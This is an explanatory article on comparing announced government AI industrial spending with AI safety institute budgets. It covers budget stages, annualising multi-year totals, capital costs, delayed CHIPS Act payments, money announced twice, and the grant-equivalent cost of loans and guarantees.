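# Comparing announced AI industrial totals with AI safety institute budgets

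## What the two kinds of figure measure

Governments spend public money on artificial intelligence in two main ways. They support the industry by helping to pay for chips, data centres and research computers, or by buying shares in AI companies. They also fund AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their dangers. A minister usually announces industrial support as one large sum for a whole programme, whereas an institute's budget usually appears as the amount it may spend in a year. Campaigners and analysts often compare the two figures, and the gap looks enormous.

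In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, launched InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute, the British safety institute, for the financial year 2025–26. At recent exchange rates, the InvestAI sum is roughly 2,600 times as large.

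Very little follows from that ratio. The Commission attached no yearly schedule to the €200 billion, which includes money it hopes other investors will supply. The £66 million is one department's allocation for twelve months. The joint conclusions annexed to a resolution of the European Parliament (2025) set the EU's whole budget for 2026, including farm payments and regional aid, at €192.8 billion in commitment appropriations, the legal permission to take on spending obligations in that year. InvestAI's €200 billion is larger than that, so it cannot be a single year of EU public money.

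### What each side pays for

The AI Security Institute researches the risks of advanced AI and their possible effects, and develops ways to reduce them, according to a July 2025 written answer by Feryal Clark, then a junior minister at DSIT (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). Much of the work is evaluation, in which staff test a company's model, before or after release, for abilities that could do serious harm. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a brief from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, lists chemical and biological risks, cybercrime and the loss of human control among the dangers that concern the British, American, Japanese and EU bodies. Institutes also help to write technical standards and coordinate with one another. The British institute has no power to regulate. A minister in the Burnham government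 has since said that it would move from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported.

The EU's nearest equivalent is the AI Office, a part of the Commission with a much wider job. It enforces the EU's AI Act and, according to the OECD, can fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports just over 40 people in the office's AI safety unit. Counting the AI Office's whole budget as "safety" therefore includes a good deal of other work. The perimeter of each side of a comparison is the list of activities counted on that side, and two honest analysts can choose different lists.

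AI industrial programmes spend mostly on hardware. InvestAI's centrepiece is a set of "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, about four times as many as the publicly supported centres the EU was already setting up. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the House of Lords that the British government's AI hardware plan totals £1.1 billion, including up to £400 million to buy new types of chip. Some of the money goes into companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI firms. Unlike grants, these stakes may eventually return money to the government.

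### The budget vocabulary

A headline total is the single sum a government announces for a programme, whatever that sum includes. The horizon is the number of years the sum covers. InvestAI has a headline total of €200 billion and no stated horizon.

Safety institutes have headline totals too. DSIT later announced £240 million for the AI Security Institute, which its detailed plans break down as £60 million a year for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. This is £6 million a year less than the previous year's £66 million, but comparing the £240 million total with that figure would make the budget appear to have almost quadrupled.

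Public money passes through several stages between announcement and payment, and each stage has its own figure. The American terms for these stages are the most exact. An authorisation is a law that permits the government to provide a sum for some purpose. It usually sets a ceiling but supplies no money itself, as the Committee for Education Funding's *Federal Budgeting 101* explains. In an appropriation, the legislature gives an agency legal power to spend, usually for one year. *Key Terms Related to Defense Spending*, a US Senate page, describes the two as sequential steps. The agency can then take on an obligation, such as a signed contract or grant that binds the government to pay. An outlay is money that the government pays out in a given year.

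Suppose a legislature authorises $500 million over five years for a national AI computing centre. In the first year it appropriates $60 million. The agency in charge signs a $50 million contract with a chip supplier, and by the end of the year it has paid $15 million of that. A journalist could truthfully describe the programme as worth $500 million, $60 million, $50 million or $15 million.

The stages do not line up neatly with calendar years. Congress can grant spending power for one year, for several years or without limit, and the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2005) defines this power as leading to "immediate or future outlays". The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a Washington think tank, found that many American science agencies were not receiving what the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had authorised for them. It also complained that there is no standard,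 timely record of AI authorisations and appropriations, which makes the American side of any comparison hard work to compile.

Spending at any of these stages can be operating or capital. Operating spending covers the costs of running something, such as salaries, rent and electricity. Capital spending buys things that last, such as buildings and machines. British budgets call operating spending "resource", and DSIT describes it as day-to-day spending, in contrast to investment. Capital spending tends to be concentrated in short periods. A data centre costs most while it is being built and equipped with chips, and then serves for years. An institute's team of researchers costs about the same every year. A single year's figure can therefore be representative of the institute's spending but not of the data centre's.

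### How published comparisons handle the problem

In September 2024 a Washington advocacy group published a table comparing institute funding across governments, in the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024). For each government it set the total funding announced for the safety institute beside private investment in AI. The institute sums came from the Centre for Future Generations, and they cover very different periods:

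| Institute | Sum | Period | Sum per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | £100m | "until 2030" | about £17m over six years |
| US | $10m | 2024/25 | $10m |
| EU AI Office | €46.5m | none given; the Center assumed five years | €9.3m |
| Canada | C$50m | five years, 2024–2029 | C$10m |
| Singapore | S$50m | none given; a set-up grant from 2022 | unknown |

The American total is the smallest in the table, as the Center argued, but the order changes when the budgets are compared per year. Canada's C$10 million a year was worth a little over US$7 million, less than the American sum, and the Center conceded that on a yearly basis the US was in the middle of the group. The EU's place depends on how many years its money is assumed to cover. Over five years, the AI Office's budget comes to about $10 million a year at the exchange rate of the time, level with the US. Over two years, it would be well over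 twice that. The Centre for Future Generations called the €46.5 million an initial budget, reallocated from existing ones, and said that the scale of later funding was unknown, so nothing in its brief supports assuming five years rather than two.

Dividing the total by the number of years is most misleading for the UK. Spread until 2030, £100 million would give the institute about £17 million a year, but DSIT gave it £66 million for 2025–26 alone. The discrepancy probably arises because the think tank's summary table combined the £100 million, which its text describes as initial investment, with a separate promise to maintain yearly funding until 2030.

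The Center for AI Policy warned that these were not "apples to apples" comparisons because the countries' AI sectors differ in size. The US invests far more in AI than any other country with an institute, so its small safety budget looks even smaller by comparison. The Center addressed the differing time periods only in one sentence, which conceded the point about yearly funding, and in a note recording its five-year assumption for the EU. It also compared safety budgets with private investment, not government spending. The ratio of public safety funding to private investment is a reasonable measure of whether oversight is keeping up with the industry, but it doesn't measure how a government divides its own budget between promoting AI and checking it.

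Lists of national AI programmes have a similar weakness. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gathers five governments' investments into a single highlight. They are not the same sort of thing:

- Canada, $2.4 billion. These are Canadian dollars, although the highlight omits the currency, so the sum is worth about a quarter less than it appears. The package, from the 2024 federal budget, pays for research computing, start-ups, small businesses and affected workers. It also pays for the Canadian safety institute, whose C$50 million is about 2% of it.
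- China, $47.5 billion. This is the third round of a state-backed fund that invests in semiconductor makers, and their chips go into far more than AI.
- France, €109 billion. The highlight calls this a commitment to AI infrastructure and names neither the payers nor the years.
- India, $1.25 billion. The programme aims to install more than 10,000 graphics processors through public-private partnerships, along with a data platform and help for start-ups.
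- Saudi Arabia, $100 billion. This is an "initiative" led by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and it includes a partnership with Google's parent company, Alphabet, worth $5–10 billion.

None of the five entries includes a time period. Elsewhere, the same chapter puts Singapore's plan at over $1 billion in five years, or a little over $200 million a year (presumably in Singapore dollars, since the source is the finance minister's budget speech). The chapter also reports a $100 billion investment firm in Abu Dhabi, but that figure is a target for the assets the firm will manage. Ranking governments by these sums would therefore place Abu Dhabi's asset target above Singapore's budget.

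The following year's edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), measures actual public awards, which is a large improvement. But one of its highlights compares $20.4 billion of American public contracts and grants over the twelve years from 2013 to 2024 with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. On those figures, private investment is 14 times public awards. The report's own data put public awards in 2024 at about $5.9 billion. Comparing that one year with private investment in 2025 raises the ratio to nearly 49, more than three times as high. Whether annualising widens or narrows a gap depends on which side covers the longer period.

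The Stanford HAI team was more careful in the body of the 2026 chapter than in its highlights. For the US, it could count obligations transaction by transaction. For Europe and the UK, it often had only the maximum value of long-running purchasing agreements, which may exceed what governments end up spending, and no systematic data on grants. It therefore reported the American and European results separately. Totals also depend on which kinds of spending are included. The SCSP put American federal spending on AI at roughly $3 billion a year in September 2024, about half of Stanford's count for that year, but it counted only research and development.

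### Four questions to put to any figure

In its October 2026 package, HM Treasury promised the AI Security Institute an additional £120 million but did not say over how many years. If the institute received it all in one year, its budget for that year would rise from the planned £60 million to £180 million. If the money were spread evenly over the three years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, the budget would be £100 million a year.

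Grants, loans and forgone tax of the same nominal value cost the public different amounts, and some support involves no payment at all. The same package includes £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide credits worth up to £200 million for using their models. These credits are in-kind support, so the lab receives computing or model access instead of cash. The £200 million figure therefore depends partly on the prices the companies set.

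An announced total may count only public money, or it may also include the private investment that the public money is meant to attract. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that when the Commission opened bidding for seven gigafactories in July 2026, it offered €10 billion of public financing and said it hoped this would attract another €20 billion from private investors. Some headlines gave €10 billion for the call, and others gave €30 billion.

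A firm commitment is public money that a government has already secured in an adopted budget. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion was committed when bidding opened. In August 2024 the UK's new Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion that its predecessor had announced the year before: £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power. Safety budgets can be uncertain too. The US institute depended on Congress for its money each year, and DSIT describes its figures for the years to 2029–30, including the AI Security Institute's £60 million a year, as planned budgets.

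## From a multi-year total to money spent in a year

To convert a headline total into yearly spending, an analyst divides it by the number of years it covers, then replaces the average with actual yearly figures wherever the government has published them. For example, HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), which set departments' budgets for several years, allocated £2 billion for AI from 2026–27 to 2029–30. The money pays for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the British government's main AI programme, which dates from January 2025 and aims to expand computing power, AI skills and the use of AI. British financial years run from April to March, so the period is four years (subtracting 2026 from 2029 would wrongly give three), and the average is £500 million a year.

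### What the £2 billion contains

The Treasury named the main components but gave no cost for the largest, a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource. Lord Vallance, the science minister, put its cost at £1 billion in a July 2025 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *University of Edinburgh* (2025).

| Component | Four-year total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Research Resource expansion | about £1,000m | £250m |
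| Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies | up to £500m | up to £125m |
| AI Security Institute | £240m | £60m |
| Tech Expert, a university training programme | £48m | £12m |
| Remainder | about £212m | £53m |

The remainder is based on a total of exactly £2 billion. HM Treasury also writes of "over £2 billion", so the remainder may be somewhat larger. It has to cover an AI Adoption Fund, among other things.

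The £2 billion programme includes the AI Security Institute, so comparing the whole sum with the institute's budget counts the institute on both sides. Taking it out leaves £1.76 billion, or £440 million a year. The Edinburgh supercomputer is not part of the programme. The Treasury listed up to £750 million for it separately, among research budgets, and Vallance said a machine of this class "is not necessarily for AI".

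### Dividing both sides

The £1.76 billion in industrial support covers four years, an average of £440 million a year. That average is a little over 7 times the institute's £60 million for 2026–27. Comparing the full four-year total with the institute's £60 million makes industrial support appear 29 times as large, which is four times the ratio based on the yearly average.

If a government spends a total T on industry over n years and S on safety each year, the yearly ratio is (T/n)/S. Using T without dividing it by n gives T/S, which is n times as large. For a five-year programme, this makes the ratio five times too high.

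Totals that cover the same years can be compared without converting them to annual figures. The £1.76 billion in industrial support is a little over 7 times the institute's four-year £240 million, the same as the ratio of the annual figures. Comparing one average year of industrial support, £440 million, with the institute's four-year total understates the gap, giving a ratio of less than 2. When the two totals cover different periods, the result is off by the ratio of their lengths, so comparing a ten-year industrial total with a four-year safety total exaggerates the gap two and a half times.

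### From the average to the yearly profile

Few programmes spend the same amount each year, so actual spending in a given year can be far from the average. One example from outside AI is the British government's fund for life sciences manufacturing, which is worth up to £520 million over the five years from 2025–26, or £104 million a year on average. DSIT planned to spend only £70 million in the first year, then moved £14.5 million of that into 2026–27 through a "budget exchange", an arrangement for carrying money into a later year. That left about £55 million, a little over half the average.

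The evidence on the AI programme is less complete. DSIT (2026) attributes a £150 million rise in one unit's capital budget mainly to the AI Research Resource and Sovereign AI, in the memorandum explaining its 2026–27 budget to Parliament. It sets aside £49.8 million that year for Sovereign AI under "financial transactions", the Treasury's term for equity investments, loans and guarantees. The Sovereign AI Unit as a whole averages up to £125 million a year. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, has another £240 million for "large-scale compute", which could include the Edinburgh machine as well as the AI Research Resource.

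None of these lines matches the £2 billion programme exactly. They suggest that Sovereign AI is starting slowly, but they don't give a better annual figure for the whole programme than the £500 million average. An analyst who uses £500 million should label it an average.

Spending in the final year is less certain than in the others. The Treasury has set capital budgets up to 2029–30 but day-to-day budgets only up to 2028–29, so any running costs in the programme's last year depend on a later decision. The money would also buy less by then. At 2% annual inflation, £500 million in 2029–30 would buy what about £471 million buys in 2026–27.

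### Cumulative totals

A total over several years can be a sum of spending or a sum of increases, and the two are easy to confuse. If a government raises an agency's yearly budget of £100 million by £10 million a year for three years, the agency spends £110 million, £120 million and £130 million. A minister could announce the total spending of £360 million, or £60 million of extra money, which is the sum of the amounts above the old budget in each year (10, 20 and 30). In the third year, the agency's budget is only £30 million higher than it was before the increases.

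British ministers have quoted both multi-year totals and annual figures, and the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees the use of official statistics in the UK, has commented on several of them. The Department for Education once claimed to be raising school budgets by £14 billion. As Schools Week reported, this was a cumulative total over three years, and the annual increase would reach £7.1 billion only in the third. The regulator accepted that the department had explained the figure in its published material, but warned that people who saw only the £14 billion claim might take it for an annual increase.

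In the 2024 election campaign, the Conservatives said that Labour's plans amounted to a £2,000 tax rise. This was a four-year total, equal to £500 a year. Full Fact's *Office for Statistics Regulation criticises Conservatives over ‘£2,000 tax rise’ claim* quotes the regulator's objection that a listener would have "no way of knowing" that the figure covered four years. The regulator had given a similar warning about defence spending a few days earlier.

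The Office for Statistics Regulation made its firmest ruling in August 2026, after the Wales Office posted that the government had delivered a £270 billion increase in defence spending over the Parliament. Cartlidge (2026), in *Complaint*, objected that this was roughly the Ministry of Defence's entire planned spending over four years. The regulator agreed that calling it an increase was "incorrect and misleading". It did not dispute the figure, and said the replacement wording, that the government "is investing £270 billion in defence over this Parliament", was more accurate.

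The regulator therefore accepts cumulative totals with a clear period and an accurate description. The Treasury's statement about the £2 billion passes that test, because it gives the years and describes the sum as an allocation. A headline reading "£2 billion more for AI" would fail it, because some of the money continues existing work, such as that of the AI Security Institute.

Civil Service World's *Spending Review* (2025) reports £1.2 billion of extra money for digital projects across government, which took the total to £1.9 billion. The £1.2 billion covers "the next three years", and the £1.9 billion covers the whole Spending Review period. Subtracting one from the other to conclude that £700 million was already there is only valid if those are the same years.

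### Data centres and payrolls

Dividing a multi-year total by its horizon works well for a payroll, but less well for a data centre's chips, which the government buys once and uses for several years. The horizon is then the payment period, which may be much shorter or longer than the equipment's useful life. For instance, the Edinburgh supercomputer's £750 million falls within budgets that end in March 2030, but the machine should enter service only in early 2028, so it will have run for about two years when those budgets end.

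Economists handle this by converting the purchase price into an equal yearly charge over the life of the equipment. The charge has to repay the price and also cover interest on the money tied up in the equipment. If P is the price, r the yearly interest rate, n the lifetime in years and A the yearly charge, then

A = P·r / (1 − (1+r)^−n)

The formula sets A so that n payments of A, one at the end of each year, are worth P today. A payment made k years from now is worth A/(1+r)^k today. Adding up the values of all n payments gives A·(1 − (1+r)^−n)/r, and setting that equal to P and solving for A gives the formula. When the interest rate r is close to zero, the charge is close to P/n.

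If €4 billion of equipment lasts five years and interest is 4%, the yearly charge is €160 million divided by 1 − 1.04^−5 (about 0.178), or about €898 million. Dividing €4 billion by five gives €800 million. Interest therefore adds about 12%, which is worth including but is much smaller than the fivefold error of comparing the whole €4 billion with one year of safety funding.

The lifetime matters more than the interest rate. Here is the same €4 billion at 4%:

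| Lifetime | Plain division | Annual cost of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | €1,333.3m | €1,441.4m |
| 5 years | €800.0m | €898.5m |
| 7 years | €571.4m | €666.4m |

Shortening the assumed life from seven years to three more than doubles the yearly cost. Changing the interest rate has a smaller effect. With a five-year life, the yearly cost is about €849 million at 2% and just over €1 billion at 8%.

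AI chips have no single correct lifetime. A chip may stop being worth running many years before it fails, because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity and floor space. The gap between generations of machine can be very large. EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, expects the new national machine to be around fifty times as powerful as the one it replaces (*UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh*, 2026). A company that trains the most advanced AI systems may want to replace its chips after about three years. University researchers without a better machine can use old chips for much longer. For a public programme, five years seems a reasonable central assumption, as long as the analyst also shows the result for three and seven.

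Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, so their annual cost should be calculated separately. Suppose €1 billion of the €4 billion pays for a building and its power connection, which last twenty years, and the other €3 billion pays for chips. At 4%, the building and connection cost about €74 million a year and the chips about €674 million. Together they cost €747 million a year, well below the €898 million that results from treating everything as chips.

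Electricity, repairs and staff are additional costs unless the government's figure already includes them. DSIT gives a "whole life" cost of £1.24 billion for the Met Office's supercomputing programme, which runs from 2018 to 2032. That sum includes data storage, hosting, support and decommissioning, so adding running costs would count them twice.

Budget categories are a poor guide to which spending needs this treatment. British capital budgets include research and development, and DSIT lists the AI Security Institute's £60 million under that heading, so a researcher's salary can count as capital just as chips do. The analyst has to look at what the money buys. Computers that an institute buys need the same formula as an industrial programme's, while rent for computing time is already a yearly cost.

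The annual charge also differs from the cash a government spends in a given year. If the government paid for the €4 billion of equipment in two equal yearly instalments, it would spend €2 billion in each of those years and nothing afterwards, while the annual charge would stay at €898 million for five years. Cash figures suit questions about this year's budget, while the annual charge is better for measuring how much a government devotes to computing over the long run and comparing that with the cost of a permanent team of safety researchers.

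### From award to payment: the CHIPS Act

Even a perfect yearly profile shows only planned spending, and the actual spending may come later. US subsidies for semiconductor factories show how slowly money can move from authorisation to spending. Congress authorised the subsidies in the defence act for the 2021 fiscal year, and the CHIPS Act of August 2022 appropriated $39 billion for them, along with $11 billion for research. The Department of Commerce then had to set up an office, write rules and review applications. In February 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the government had spent less than half a percent of the money. The department made its first award in September 2024, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025).

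By July 2025 Commerce had awarded $30.9 billion in grants but had paid out only about $6 billion, MeriTalk reported. Commerce generally pays when a company reaches an agreed milestone, such as completing a building or producing a minimum number of chips. Some milestones run until October 2033.

By April 2026, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), payments had reached $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion awarded, or 42%. Much of that increase came from a change to Intel's contract. In August 2025 Commerce dropped Intel's remaining milestones in exchange for shares in the company and treated its projects as complete. Intel has received its full $7.865 billion. The other companies together have received about $5.2 billion of their $23.3 billion, or 22%.

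A yearly average would hide how uneven the payments were. Spread evenly from August 2022 to October 2033, the $39 billion comes to about $3.5 billion a year. Actual payments were close to zero for the first year and a half, and roughly $7 billion in the nine months to April 2026.

Commerce can also cancel signed awards. It cancelled $7.8 billion of the $11 billion for research. Most of that was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run a national semiconductor research centre. Commerce cancelled it after concluding that the creation of Natcast had broken federal law. By mid-2026 Commerce had spent $506.8 million of the research money, about 5%. It can also demand back money it has already paid for a factory if the company fails to complete the project by an agreed date.

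A safety institute usually has a much shorter delay between appropriation and spending. Most of its costs are salaries and computing, so it spends most of a year's budget within the year. Comparing appropriations therefore makes current industrial spending look larger than it is, often for several years. Comparing outlays early in a programme understates the industrial side, because it leaves out billions that the government has already promised under contract. The best comparison shows both appropriations and outlays, and uses the same stage for both sides of any one ratio.

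### The Edinburgh supercomputer

British budgets pass through similar stages under different names. A Spending Review sets limits for several years. Parliament then votes on each department's budget each year through the Main Estimate, and a Supplementary Estimate revises it before the year ends. The final accounts record the "outturn", which is what the department actually spent.

Ministers can announce a project before it has passed any of these stages. In the March 2023 budget, the Conservative government promised £900 million for the AI Research Resource and an "exascale" supercomputer, which can do a billion billion calculations a second. The government later named EPCC as the preferred host, according to an answer recorded by Parallel Parliament. The promises later grew to £1.3 billion, including £800 million for the supercomputer. Labour cancelled that £1.3 billion in August 2024 but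 kept another £300 million for the AI Research Resource because, The Herald reported, that money was already in place and had gone out to the programme.

The two parties still disagree about whether the supercomputer ever had any funding. In a September 2024 answer in Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024), the minister Feryal Clark wrote, "No new funding was allocated for it." In an exchange in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025), Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told MPs that the Treasury had never committed the money. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* quotes him as saying that the programme "did not exist in the first place".

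The Conservative Andrew Griffith gave a different account, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Dawn Butler and Andrew Griffith* (2024). He said UKRI was to pay for the computer from its budget of nearly £9 billion a year, which the Conservatives planned to increase. He also said Kyle's predecessor had told UKRI's chief executive in writing that the project was a priority.

Both accounts could be largely true. UKRI could have paid for the machine without new money from the Treasury, but it would then have had less for other research unless its budget grew as the Conservatives intended. On Griffith's account, the £800 million was a plan for using UKRI's present and future budgets, so it should not count as additional public money. It was also not a firm commitment, because the growth he described depended on a Spending Review that had not taken place. Even so, Edinburgh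 had spent £31 million in the expectation that the project would go ahead, according to Times Higher Education.

Ten months after the cancellation, the same Labour government restored the project with up to £750 million, as Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* (2025) reports. This time the money was in the Spending Review, within DSIT's capital budgets for 2026–27 to 2029–30. Construction of the building began in June 2026, and its frame was complete by September, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026). The supercomputer was still in procurement that autumn, and EPCC (2026) expects it to enter service in the first quarter of 2028, five years after the original announcement. The government has probably not yet spent most of the £750 million, since the computer is likely to cost far more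 than the building.

### Old money announced as new

Governments often announce the same money several times, and each announcement can be true. A minister may reveal part of a budget before the rest, launch a strategy with money from an existing programme, or repeat a sum in a progress report. Adding these announcements together counts the same money more than once.

The British AI programme has already produced several such announcements. A few days before the 2025 Spending Review, the prime minister, Keir Starmer, pledged £1 billion for AI infrastructure. This appears to be the £1 billion that Vallance later gave as the cost of expanding the AI Research Resource, which the £2 billion pays for. In November 2025 ministers published an AI for Science Strategy worth up to £137 million, and techUK's *UK Government launches ‘AI for Science Strategy’* (2025) notes that this money also came from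 the £2 billion. In January 2026 the government advertised the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million again in a progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Adding these three figures to the £2 billion would give more than £3.6 billion, although the programme is worth only about £2 billion.

A fund described as "new" may not involve any additional money. In October 2024 the government announced the £520 million life sciences manufacturing fund as new, and it had not existed before that year. The Treasury "confirmed" the fund in June 2025, and DSIT was still calling it "a new Life Sciences Innovative Manufacturing Fund" in May 2026, both without adding any money to it.

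When two announcements give the same sum, the same money may have been announced twice. In June 2026 the government published its AI Hardware Plan. *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026), a report by the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani, describes the plan's £750 million for a national AI supercomputer as a new allocation. The Treasury had promised the same amount for Edinburgh a year earlier. The £750 million in the plan may be that money under another name, or money for a second machine. Until someone traces both sums to lines in a departmental budget, it is unsafe to add them together or to treat them as one.

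The most useful check is whether the finance ministry has raised the department's budget since the last settlement. DSIT reports this every year in the memorandum on its Main Estimate. In the 2026–27 memorandum, published in May 2026, DSIT states that the Treasury had provided no additional funding since the 2025 Spending Review. DSIT therefore had to fund the AI for Science Strategy and the other packages it had announced for that year from its existing budget.

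After cancelling most of the CHIPS research awards, the US Department of Commerce used the same appropriation to make three new awards worth $900 million, including $500 million for a company that uses AI to develop semiconductor materials. It also announced nine preliminary awards worth about $2 billion for quantum computing. The awards and recipients are new, but Congress provided the money in 2022, so adding these awards to the original $11 billion would count the same dollars twice.

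## What loans, guarantees and equity stakes cost the public

A €1 billion grant to a company costs the government €1 billion. If the government lends the money instead, it expects to get most of it back. If it guarantees a bank's loan, it pays only when the borrower defaults, and if it buys shares, it can later sell them. Announcements of AI programmes often add all these forms of support together at face value, which is the full amount lent, guaranteed or invested. Safety institutes' spending is almost entirely cash, although the American centre's budget has included a loan. An analyst therefore has to estimate the cash equivalent of the industrial total before comparing it with a safety institute's budget.

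### The gift inside a loan

A loan contains a gift when the borrower pays less interest than a private lender would charge. The grant equivalent measures that gift. It is the face value minus the present value of the repayments at the market rate. If F is the face value, C_t the payment due in year t, m the market interest rate and n the length of the loan in years, then

G = F − Σ C_t / (1+m)^t, summed from t = 1 to n

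Suppose a government lends a data-centre company €1 billion for ten years at 2%, when a bank would have charged 6%. The company pays €20 million in interest each year and repays the €1 billion at the end. Discounted at 6%, the ten interest payments are worth about €147 million today and the final repayment about €558 million. The government has exchanged €1 billion for payments worth about €706 million, so the subsidy is about €294 million.

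The company saves €40 million in interest each year for ten years, which makes the subsidy worth €294 million today. The €40 million is the figure to compare with an institute's yearly budget, because using the full €1 billion loan would make the government's yearly contribution look 25 times as large.

The size of the gift also depends on the repayment schedule. If the company repaid €100 million of the principal every year, the gift would fall to about €176 million, because the company would have less of the cheap loan outstanding each year.

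Annual cash spending is a poor measure of a loan's cost. A government that lends €1 billion pays out the full amount in the first year and receives money in every later year, so the cost looks far too high at first and negative afterwards.

### Guarantees

With a guarantee, the government promises to repay a lender if the borrower does not. The expected cost is the probability of default, times the share of the loan lost in a default, times the amount guaranteed, minus any fees the government charges. If the government guarantees a €1 billion loan with a 5% chance of default over its life, and the lender would lose 60% of the money in a default, the expected cost is €30 million before fees. An up-front fee of 1% would reduce the cost to €20 million.

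The €30 million is an average. The government will probably pay nothing, and otherwise something like €600 million. Such averages are reliable for thousands of mortgages but much less so for a few AI data centres, because the owners all depend on demand for computing and several might default at once if it collapsed. The EU's promise to buy computing time from its gigafactories also protects lenders, but the EU receives a service for its money.

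### The official methods

In the US, the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires agencies to record the lifetime cost of a loan or guarantee, called the credit subsidy cost, when they commit to it. The agency estimates what the government will pay out and what it will get back, allowing for defaults, and discounts both at the interest rate on Treasury bonds of similar length. For most programmes with a positive cost, Congress appropriates only that cost, and the agency borrows the rest of the loan money from the Treasury.

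The value of the loans a government guarantees can be far larger than the amount it budgets for the cost of those guarantees. *The Inflation Reduction Act and DOE loan programs* (Hansen, 2022) describes how Congress authorised another $40 billion of guarantees for innovative energy projects, about eleven times the $3.6 billion it appropriated to cover their cost.

EU state-aid rules limit how much member states may help companies, so the rules convert each kind of support into a "gross grant equivalent", the pre-tax grant that would be worth as much to the company. For a loan, the Commission compares the interest rate with a reference rate, which is a base rate plus a margin of 0.6 to 10 percentage points that depends on the borrower's credit rating and collateral. The EU method measures the company's benefit, whereas the American method measures the government's expected loss.

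When the EU guarantees investments from its own budget, it sets cash aside against future claims, which it calls provisioning. InvestEU, its main guarantee scheme, began with a guarantee of about €26 billion and a provisioning rate of 40%, or about €10.5 billion. The provision is a reserve against bad outcomes, and the EU can reuse any money it doesn't need. The expected loss should be lower still, so the guarantee has at least three defensible values: the full amount, the provision and the expected loss.

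The OECD estimates "below-market finance" from companies' accounts, which helps where state banks do not publish the terms of their loans. It compares the interest a company pays with what a similarly creditworthy borrower would pay on the market. For state shareholdings, it compares the company's returns with those that private investors would require. This method can reveal support that appears in no budget, but its accuracy depends on the estimated market rates.

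### The dispute over risk

The methods differ mainly in the discount rate they use. In the example above, the 6% that a bank would charge might include 3% for the government's own borrowing cost, 1% for average losses from defaults, and 2% to compensate the bank for the risk that defaults come in a recession, when investors can least afford them.

The American method counts the first two parts but leaves out the third, the reward for risk. In effect, it discounts the promised payments at 4%, which puts the cost of the €1 billion loan at €162 million. A "fair-value" estimate includes all three parts and gives the full €294 million.

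The choice of method can turn a government-wide saving into a cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* covers $1.9 trillion of new federal loans and guarantees. Over their lifetime, they would save the government $15.3 billion under the 1990 law's method but cost it $51.9 billion at fair value. Both estimates use the same projected payments and defaults.

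As a share of the money lent or guaranteed, the cost is −0.8% by the official method and 2.7% at fair value. The fair-value cost is higher for all 94 programmes that CBO examined. The gap is widest, at 20.8 percentage points, for guarantees on loans to firms that make long-term investments in small businesses. Housing loans, which carry less market risk, have a gap of 2.3 points. Publicly backed AI ventures look more like the small-business investments than the housing loans.

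A table from the National Taxpayers Union, an advocacy group that favours fair-value accounting, covers CBO's reports for 2018 to 2026. The official method showed a saving in seven of those nine years, while fair value showed a cost in all nine.

Supporters of fair value argue that the cost of credit programmes should reflect market risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs*. The government can borrow cheaply because taxpayers back its debt, and they have to cover the losses when loans go bad. CBO also considers fair value the more comprehensive measure. Opponents reply that the government doesn't pay a market-risk premium to anyone, so including one in the budget would record spending that, on average, never takes place, and would make a loan look more expensive than a grant with the same expected cash cost.

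Fair value is the better measure for comparing industrial support with safety funding, because the aim is to count what the government has given the industry, and companies benefit from not having to pay a private lender for risk. Opponents of fair value have a good point about forecasting the deficit, and the official figure is worth showing alongside it, since the budget records that figure. CBO notes that its calculation leaves out a programme's administrative costs, so neither figure is quite complete.

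### The CHIPS Act's loans

The CHIPS Act's $39 billion for semiconductor factories can pay for loans as well as grants. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) says that up to $6 billion of it may cover the cost of direct loans and guarantees. At a subsidy rate (the cost as a share of the amount lent) of 20%, that $6 billion would support $30 billion of loans, and at 8% it would support $75 billion. The $6 billion is part of the $39 billion, so adding the two would count it twice.

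GAO found that by July 2025 the Department of Commerce had awarded $30.9 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans to two companies. Together these total $36.4 billion.

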